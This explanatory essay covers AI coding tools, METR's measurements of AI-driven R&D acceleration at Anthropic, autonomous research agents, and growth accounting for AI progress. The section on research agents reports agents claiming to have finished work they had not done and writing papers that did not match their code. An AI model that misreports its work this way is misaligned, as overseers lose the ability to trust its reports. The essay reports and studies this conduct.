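The limit has not yet reduced submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September. The limit probably has little effect on the pace of AI, because researchers can also post papers on their own websites and frontier companies keep many of their methods secret. An engineer trying to relieve arXiv's bottleneck would now do better to build moderation tools than to make the website faster.

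## AI coding tools and the pace of AI research

An AI coding tool connects a language model to a programmer's code. The simplest tools suggest the next few lines. Newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, are agents, in which the model reads and edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. Programmers call the software around the model a scaffold. Improving the scaffold, unlike improving the model, is an indirect contribution to AI.

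Unlike compilers and version control, AI coding tools help developers build the models that the next tools will run on. A better coding agent can help its developer finish a better model sooner, and that model makes a better agent possible, whereas a faster version of Git does little to make the next version faster. In an early, small example, AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to cut Gemini's own training time by 1%.

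As a simplification, suppose a better scaffold makes AI research 1% faster, and the better models that result make research faster by a further *r* percent. If each further gain leads to another in the same proportion, then

total gain, in percent = 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

With an *r* of 0.2, the 1% becomes 1.25%, and with an *r* of 0.5 it becomes 2%. If *r* were 1 or more, the gains would keep growing until something, such as a chip shortage, limited them. The true value of *r* is unknown, and most of the evidence concerns the first step, how much the tools help now.

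### Time, value and pace

People who claim that AI has made programmers faster often confuse the time a coding task takes, the value a worker produces, and the pace of AI progress. If a researcher spends two days of a five-day week writing code, a tool that makes coding three times as fast saves one and a third days. The same week's work then takes three and two-thirds days, so the researcher is 1.36 times as fast overall.

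The value of the researcher's work may rise by less than that, because people with a fast tool take on jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard when a plain chart would do. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises measures like "fraction of work done by AIs" for ignoring this change in what a company does. Value can also rise by more than 1.36 times if AI makes important new work possible. Even if a researcher produces twice as much value, models don't improve twice as fast, because progress also depends on chips and on how long experiments take.

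### METR's trials of coding time

Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known experiment on how AI affects coding time. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Every developer did some tasks with AI and others without it, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

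In METR's study, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

The developers needed to check the AI's code. METR (2025) also gave an AI agent a small set of the same tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Large open-source projects have standards for documentation and style that tests don't cover. These developers also knew their own code so well that they had less to gain from AI help.

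The trial was small, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. The 19% figure is therefore weak evidence about current tools. The developers' misjudgement still matters because most later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) calls the signal from its data unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. These are probably the tasks AI helps with most, so the experiment missed part of the benefit.

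With AI, developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown. Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to define, since a developer can start one and do something else while it works.

A trial of this kind gets harder to run as the tools improve, because the extra effort of doing the comparison tasks without AI keeps growing. METR's later studies used a survey and one company's internal data instead.

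### What workers say about the value of their work

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, and the rest included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed companies or teams. Three questions were about the value of respondents' work. The first asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and the third asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Somebody whose work is worth twice as much with AI should answer two months to the first question, about two copies to the second and one half to the third. A fourth question, about speed, asked how much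 longer their tasks would have taken without AI.

The median answers to the value questions implied that AI had multiplied the value of people's work by 1.4 to 2, while the median for speed was 3. METR had predicted that the speed figure would be higher, because people do extra tasks that AI makes quick but that don't matter much. For one of the value questions, respondents also gave estimates for the past and future. The median was 1.3× for March 2025, 2× for March 2026 and 2.5× for March 2027.

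The figure for 2025 is somewhat doubtful, because METR's first trial was under way that March and measured a slowdown. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since they cover different people and one measures value while the other measures time. But the developers in the trial also believed that AI was helping them, even though it was slowing them down.

METR lists several other weaknesses. Many respondents came from its own staff's networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. The months and fraction questions should have produced matching answers but didn't. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Only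 one of the seven clearly had agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected this person was producing more work rather than better work.

The median participant also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This result is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR gives it little weight because METR had to estimate salaries and because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit.

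Surveys inside AI companies have had similar problems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR now recommends asking managers about the value their staff produce, since managers already have to judge whether AI tools are worth their cost.

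### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A more direct way to measure the pace of AI progress is to look at the models themselves. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

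The public part of the case relies on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI developed the index, and Anthropic has its own version. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
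| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

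METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, and without help from AI it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

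This share is the hardest part of the assessment to check. Readers can't repeat METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. The lack of payment gives readers some reason to trust METR's judgement.

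The result was higher than some informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with ever less human help.) Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with the release of Mythos. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

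### Agents that do research alone

AI agents working on their own have beaten human experts at some research tasks with a clear score, such as making a small language model train faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples but points out that much AI research has no score to improve. Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing and notice when an approach has failed.

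To test agents on this kind of work, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to a major conference.

The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets, some of which they had made up. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. They also spent less than half of their model budget.

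The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But they pointed to specific faults, and the AI reviewers had found many of the same ones. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures.

A larger test suggests that the result was not due to an unlucky choice of two papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports on nine agents that each attempted the research behind 15 papers. In 90 of the 135 submissions, the agent's paper did not match its code, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done. Under a lenient standard that counted near misses, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, came close on four of the 15 papers, and five agents came close on none.

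### How all of these results can be true

An agent that can't complete a research project alone can still save researchers a lot of time. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at engineering but bad at choosing questions and judging results. At Anthropic, people can choose the questions and throw away bad results while agents do the engineering. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each. An agent could do well on most of these tasks and still fail every test that requires all of them.

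The results also concern different kinds of progress. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, where a developer can try many changes and keep whatever raises the score. Agents are good at this kind of search. The questions in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had no such score, so the agents had to judge what counted as good evidence and when to change direction, and they judged both badly.

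Anthropic's staff also have stronger models than outsiders and can run them at a much larger scale. This may explain part of the difference, but *Into the Unknown* included some of the newest public models, and most of those models' submissions failed too. METR's 2025 trial is the easiest result to reconcile, since it tested much weaker models with people who needed little help.

METR's survey is harder to reconcile with a doubling of progress. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more, perhaps tenfold, because their work is only one of several inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but far above the 1.4 to 2 times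 in the survey. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, warns that a company's code output can exaggerate how much faster its researchers work if they spend much of their time on other things.

Part of the gap could be real, because the survey took place half a year earlier and most respondents had only public models. AI may also speed up progress in ways that don't save anybody time, for example by producing training data. Or the acceleration may be smaller than METR's central estimate. METR gets an acceleration of 1.4 times when it includes all developers' models, and researchers would need far less than a tenfold gain to produce that.

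If human judgement were the main limit, the acceleration should level off once agents do nearly all the engineering. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine this claim.

### Whether to build another Cursor

Around the release of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, a programmer asked on an AI risk forum whether building tools like Cursor was good or bad. The programmer thought the work looked fun and that a competitor could make plenty of easy improvements, but preferred "not destroying the world".

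The main argument in favour was that better tools reveal what models can already do. A model may be capable of much more than it achieves with a poor scaffold, a gap participants called a scaffolding overhang. If the gap is large, a company may release a model after testing it and finding it below a danger threshold, only for someone to add a better scaffold a month later. Good public scaffolds would make the company's tests more realistic and avoid a sudden jump in capability. The programmer also expected a coding scaffold to add little general ability, because it would contain things like instructions for writing good software tests.

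One person who replied avoided such work for nearly the opposite reason. They suspected that scaffolding might be most of what separated existing models from superintelligent agents, and that a model like o1 with a perfect scaffold might already be able to improve itself slowly. The programmer answered that a simple tool for running commands already provided most of what this person had in mind, and that many people were working on the problem but had not solved it.

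Another reply was that better tools make it more profitable to train better models. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the overhang. Customers who pay for a coding agent also pay for the model behind it, and some of that money can fund the next model.

Later evidence weakens both sides of the argument about overhang. Model developers now sell their own scaffolds, and half of the people in METR's survey regularly used Claude Code. People would therefore learn less about AI capabilities from one more product than they might have in 2024, and it would also speed up research less. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, switching to a different model with its maker's own scaffold changed little, which suggests that a poor scaffold was not the reason for weak research performance. However, this was only one comparison on one paper, and a scaffold designed for research might do better.

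The programmer also considered forbidding customers to use the tool for machine-learning engineering and adding technical measures to make it bad at this. That would require keeping the code secret so that users couldn't remove the measures. A ban would hardly affect frontier companies, which can use their own agents, but it might slow smaller AI developers that rely on bought tools. The money argument would still apply, because customers who write ordinary software would still be paying for the models.

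## Dividing AI progress among its inputs

Economists divide growth among its causes with a method called growth accounting. Robert Solow used it in 1957 to estimate how much of America's economic growth came from more machinery and how much from better technology. Applied to AI, it gives a rough idea of what money, chips and software have each contributed.

### How to calculate the shares

Effective compute is the product of spending, price-performance, utilisation and software efficiency, so its growth factor is the product of theirs. Suppose spending doubles and a dollar buys eight times as much calculation. Effective compute then rises 16-fold, or four doublings. Better chips account for three of those doublings, or 75% of the growth.

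Logarithms do the same for less convenient numbers, because they turn the product into a sum:

ln(effective compute growth) = ln(spending growth) + ln(price-performance growth) + ln(utilisation growth) + ln(software-efficiency growth)

Each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by the total.

It is easiest to start with training compute alone and leave software efficiency out. By Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training compute grows 5× a year, training costs 3.5× and chip performance per dollar 1.49×. The chips' share is therefore

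ln(1.49) / ln(5) = 0.40 / 1.61 ≈ 25%

Spending accounts for 78%. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, partly because the compute figure starts in 2020 and the chip figure in 2023. Price-performance grew about 30% a year over a longer period, and using that rate would reduce the chips' share to 16%.

Adding software efficiency makes the result much less certain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that software efficiency grows about 10× a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. If utilisation stays constant, the shares of effective compute are as follows.

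| Software-efficiency growth per year | Spending | Chips | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 10× | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 50× | 23% | 7% | 70% |

The chips' share falls from 17% to 7% across the table, although the chips are the same in every row.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73, about 600 times less.

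In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests how this total might break down.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The third row includes most of the work of compiler and GPU-kernel engineers. It covers advances such as FlashAttention, shorter number formats and better ways to divide a training run among chips. The data row reflects the change from GPT-2's training data, which came from web pages linked on Reddit, to a carefully filtered collection of educational text.

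Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend of 30% a year for seven years. Byrnes chose the other three to make the product 600, and says he didn't check them in detail. Many other combinations would fit equally well. If optimisation had contributed 5× and data 4×, the product would still be 600, but optimisation's share would be 25% instead of 14%.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) tests two of the guesses. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by 12×, and moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design reduced it by 3.7×. Byrnes guessed 8× and 5×, so he had the order right and the sizes roughly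 right.

But the two gains overlapped. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, while changing both the data and the design saved only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Growth accounting assumes that separate gains multiply. If algorithms and data together contributed 15× instead of Byrnes's 40×, his other two factors would bring the total to 225×, not 600×. The experiment used different tests and small models, so it doesn't refute his split, but it shows how easily the factors in such an account can match the total by chance.

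### Falling prices for running models

Researchers can also use prices to divide up progress in inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Gundlach and colleagues separated this fall into shrinking profit margins, better hardware and a remainder they call algorithmic progress. Any company can run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The prices of closed models fell faster, and the researchers attributed the difference to shrinking margins. They then divided the open models' price decline by the improvement in hardware, which left a remainder of about 3× a year.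 On a logarithmic scale, 3× is about two-thirds of a fivefold fall and about half of a tenfold one.

The "algorithmic" remainder includes better training data and distillation, which Byrnes thinks is the main cause. It also includes faster GPU kernels and better inference software, since these make a model cheaper to run without changing the price of a chip. The 3× therefore includes inference engineers' work, but nobody can tell from that figure how much of it is theirs.

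Newer estimates of the total are higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If chips improved by 1.49× a year, they account for about 16% of the 13-fold annual fall.

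Some of the fall in prices has nothing to do with technology. Roodman and Bye find that prices drop 75× a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen further than costs.

Estimates of the price decline also depend on the method. Epoch AI's older *AI inference price trends* found that prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level of performance. It used the price per token, which doesn't account for newer models often writing many more tokens before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues counted those tokens and got lower figures.

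These figures all measure how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, not how quickly the best models improve. The cost of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

### The dispute over software efficiency

In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly 3× a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

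They trained small models with and without various improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than 2×, but together they made a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) 7.9× as efficient as an LSTM (the design it replaced). Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so these gains overlapped too. Even with generous estimates for untested improvements, they could explain less than 100× of the 22,000×.

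Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× at a low level of performance to 29× at a higher one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers estimated these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
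| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two gains grow with scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. A 6.5× gap remains between 3,360 and 22,000.

This makes the rate of software progress depend on the baseline. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, but kept training larger models. If a transformer is 20 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 200 times as efficient at the scale of 2025, there is a tenfold software gain over those seven years relative to LSTMs, but none relative to the 2018 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in which efficiency grows 63% a year with one baseline and not at all with the other.

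If they are right, accounts of this kind give software some credit that belongs partly to chips and spending. The transformer's extra advantage appeared only because developers could afford larger training runs, and that advantage would stop growing if compute stopped growing.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 budget in the table is more than 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the 352× figure. The researchers also say that more careful tuning might make LSTMs look better at large scale.

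Ho has another reason to doubt that algorithms alone explain rapid progress. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Better data could explain much of the difference. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain.

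Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects four estimates of efficiency growth, which are the first four in this table.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|
| Prices of open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3.2× |
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Training of image-recognition models | 2.5× |
| Language-model inventions that don't depend on scale | 1.1× |
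| Public designs and data, small models (Patel and Han) | 1.6× |
| All training, including later stages (Ho's guess) | 10× |

They differ partly because they measure different things. The 1.1× leaves out the transformer's growing advantage and most improvements in data, while Ho's 10× includes data and the later stages of training that teach models to reason. Even for a single definition, the estimates are fragile. Ho, who co-wrote the study behind the 2.7×, says it assumed that all developers' software was equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

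The answer also depends on the models examined. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Better methods mattered much more among smaller models, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a particular modest score fell 50-fold.

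Their frontier result probably exaggerates the role of compute. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which came out 19 months later, and estimate that compute increased nearly 5,000-fold. At Epoch AI's rate of 5× a year, compute would have grown only about 13-fold in that time. Llama 2 was well behind the strongest models of 2023, so much of the increase came from comparing an ordinary model with a frontier one.

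### Why systems engineers' work disappears

For people who write GPU kernels or run clusters, the main problem is that accounts often record their work as something else. One cause is the unit. Researchers commonly estimate training compute with the formula

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

because each weight takes part in about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. This measures how much arithmetic the training needs and ignores how long it takes. FlashAttention made attention nearly six times as fast while doing slightly more arithmetic, so an account in operations shows no gain from it. An account in dollars, like the one for GPT-2, does, because a faster run costs less.

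A subtler problem arises when engineers restore utilisation instead of raising it. In Byrnes's example, the company's utilisation fell from 60% to 40% and then recovered. Suppose the company had 10,000 chips and bought another 10,000.

| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Useful output, in chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
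| After the repair | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

Without the engineers, doubling the number of chips would have raised output by only a third. But someone who compares only the first and last rows would give the chips all the credit and the engineers none, because the number of chips and the output both double while utilisation stays the same.

Going through the table one row at a time gives a different answer. The purchase raised output by 1.33× and the repair raised it by 1.5×. On a logarithmic scale, the engineers' share is

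ln(1.5) / ln(2) = 0.405 / 0.693 ≈ 58%

This isn't the only reasonable answer either, because the engineers were fixing a problem that the new chips had caused. If they had written the same code before the purchase, it might have gained nothing, and the chips would have doubled output. The Shapley method, which Mertens and colleagues use to divide differences in performance among their causes, averages each contribution over the possible orders and would give the engineers 29%. Their share of the credit can therefore be 0%, 29% or 58%, depending on the method.

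Any of these is consistent as long as the shares add up to 100%. The mistake is to take the chips' contribution from one method and the engineers' from another. An outside analyst may report that the company's compute doubled, which already includes the repair. If the company then reports the repair as a 1.5× gain in software efficiency, and somebody multiplies the two, effective compute appears to have tripled:

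2 × 1.5 = 3

Useful output only doubled, so this counts the repair twice.

Byrnes suspects that something like this explains a well-known estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency gains, including ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware, were worth about 4× a year. At that rate, training would become 16,000 times as efficient in seven years, which Byrnes finds hard to believe. Byrnes acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about training frontier models. Amodei may also have meant only that the current rate is 4×. But anyone who multiplies a developer's own figure for software progress by an outside estimate of compute growth should check that the two don't overlap.

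New number formats can also lead to double counting. When a chip supports shorter numbers, its peak speed per dollar rises, and analysts record better hardware. The developer's staff may still have to change the training method to preserve the model's accuracy, and they may record the same saving as better software.

Raising utilisation also can't supply growth year after year, because a company at 40% utilisation can gain at most 2.5×. Utilisation can easily fall when chips get faster. Beam's GPUs had more than twice the peak speed of Llama 3's, but each did hardly any more useful work.

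Researchers who design models also do some of this hidden work. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable at all, for example by keeping training stable. In an account of past growth, most of that value is attributed to compute.

### Average shares and the next improvement

A factor's share of past progress depends on how much it has grown, which is a poor guide to the value of improving it now. Effective compute is the product of its factors, so a 1% rise in any of them raises it by 1%. A 1% gain in utilisation is therefore worth as much as a 1% gain in price-performance, even though chips supplied about a quarter of the growth in training compute and utilisation supplied little or none.

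The shares also can't be used to predict what would happen if one factor stopped growing, because the others might change in response. If chips stopped getting cheaper, subtracting that factor's share gives training compute growth of 3.5× a year instead of 5×. But developers might spend more to make up the difference, or less because each dollar bought less than they had hoped. Software gains would also slow if they depend on scale.

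Dividing a group's share by the number of people in it doesn't give the value of one more person either. Byrnes's 2.5× for optimisation includes early changes such as the original FlashAttention. An engineer who starts on attention now is more likely to gain a few percent, because the easiest large improvement is already widely used. Using the average would credit that engineer with part of the earlier discovery. To estimate what the next few percent are worth, one has to work out how much they improve the whole system, given its other bottlenecks.

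## How much of a tool's gain reaches AI progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half waiting for training runs to finish. A tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts a week's work to 0.55 weeks, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done (1/0.55). If coding took no time at all, output would only double, because the waiting would remain.

This is Amdahl's law, which also limited how much AlphaEvolve's faster kernel could shorten Gemini's training. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then

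overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A commenter in the forum thread *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* applied Amdahl's law to a list of 200 activities in AI research. Even if AI became vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at another 40, the last ten would still be at least 1% of the work, so progress could become at most 100 times as fast. Someone replied that AI systems might do those ten no better than people but 30 times as quickly, which would raise the limit to 3,000 times.

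Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a researcher whose coding takes almost no time might run more careful tests on small models and wait for fewer tests on large ones. The amount a very good tool can speed up AI progress depends largely on how far researchers can make such swaps, though this hardly matters for a slightly better tool.

### Small gains and shares of spending

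Economists faced a similar problem when they asked how much one industry's progress adds to a whole economy. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, for a small gain,

growth in total output = supplier's productivity gain × (supplier's sales / total output)

If steelmakers with sales worth 2% of total output become 1% more productive, total output rises by 0.02%. The steelmakers can now make the same steel with 1% less labour, energy and equipment, and other industries can use what they save.

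Hulten's theorem requires competitive markets, in which prices match costs and resources go wherever they are worth most. The AI supply chain doesn't fully meet these conditions. Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make. Git and GCC are free, so weighting them by sales would give them a weight of zero. It makes more sense to weight a free tool by the cost of what it saves, such as GPU time for a compiler.

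Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar rule for AI research. If a company divides its research budget well, the progress it gets from 1% more of an input is proportional to that input's share of spending. This is because the last dollar spent on compute then adds as much progress as the last dollar spent on staff. Otherwise the company could gain by moving money from one to the other. If it spends twice as much on compute as on staff, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so it must also add twice as much progress. If the company has divided its budget badly, the shares reflect only what its managers believe about each input's effect.

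Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. By that estimate, a tool that made all researchers 1% more productive would raise a company's research effort by about 0.33%. If the tool helped only with coding, and coding was half of the researchers' work, the gain would be about 0.17%.

Old estimates of these shares can mislead because spending changes quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

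### Cheap but essential inputs

Under Hulten's theorem, an essential input can look unimportant because it makes up a small share of total cost. Suppose cables and switches account for 10% of a cluster's cost. If they became 1% cheaper, the same budget would buy a cluster only 0.1% larger, so their marginal contribution is small. Their total contribution is large, because thousands of GPUs could not train a model together without them.

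The theorem therefore breaks down for large changes. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi corrected it in 2019 by taking into account how a supplier's share changes along the way. For a fairly large shock,

change in total output ≈ size of shock × average of the supplier's shares before and after

The oil crises of the 1970s show how much a change in spending share can affect the estimated loss. World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of total output in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, because buyers could not easily do without it. Baqaee and Farhi treated the crises as a 13% fall in supply. With the 1972 share, the estimated loss is 13% × 1.8%, or 0.23% of world output. With the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7%, it is 0.61%, about 2.6 times as much.

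As an essential input becomes cheap, buyers spend a smaller share of their money on it, and each further improvement adds less. Hulten's theorem therefore tends to understate the harm from losing an essential input and overstate the benefit of making it much better. An AI developer that lost most of its chips would probably suffer more than one would predict from the chips' share of its budget.

### Inputs that help to make other inputs

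Engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips, so a better chip makes the next one slightly cheaper to design. The economist Charles Jones analysed such loops in 2011. If a share *m* of the cost of making something is spent on the thing itself, a 1% improvement eventually grows to 1/(1 − *m*) percent, by the same series as for AI coding tools. If computing made up 5% of the cost of designing and making a chip, a 1% improvement would grow to 1.05%. The true share is probably small, because most of the money goes on engineers, factories and materials. In a whole economy, goods that companies buy to make other goods make up about half the value of production, so the multiplier is about two.

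Hulten's theorem already includes this multiplier because a supplier's sales include what it sells to other producers. This is also why the sales of all suppliers add up to much more than an economy's total output. Multiplying a sales share by 1/(1 − *m*) would count the same gains twice.

The loop may be much stronger for AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises software efficiency by about 1%, which adds 0.065 points to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. They then ask how much one extra point speeds up research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so 0.065 points add another 0.6% to research effort. At that rate, the original 1% would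 eventually grow to about 2.4%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would raise the 1% to only 1.4%. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each point made research more than 15% more productive. The 9% is below that threshold, but it is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers.

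### What happens when one input runs short

Economists often describe bottlenecks with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to AI research, it is

research output = [*a* × compute^ρ + (1 − *a*) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Research output here means the pace of software progress. Output, compute and labour are all set to 1 today. The weight *a* is compute's share, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, compute and labour are interchangeable. If ρ is negative, each input limits what a company can gain from more of the other, and the limit gets tighter as ρ falls.

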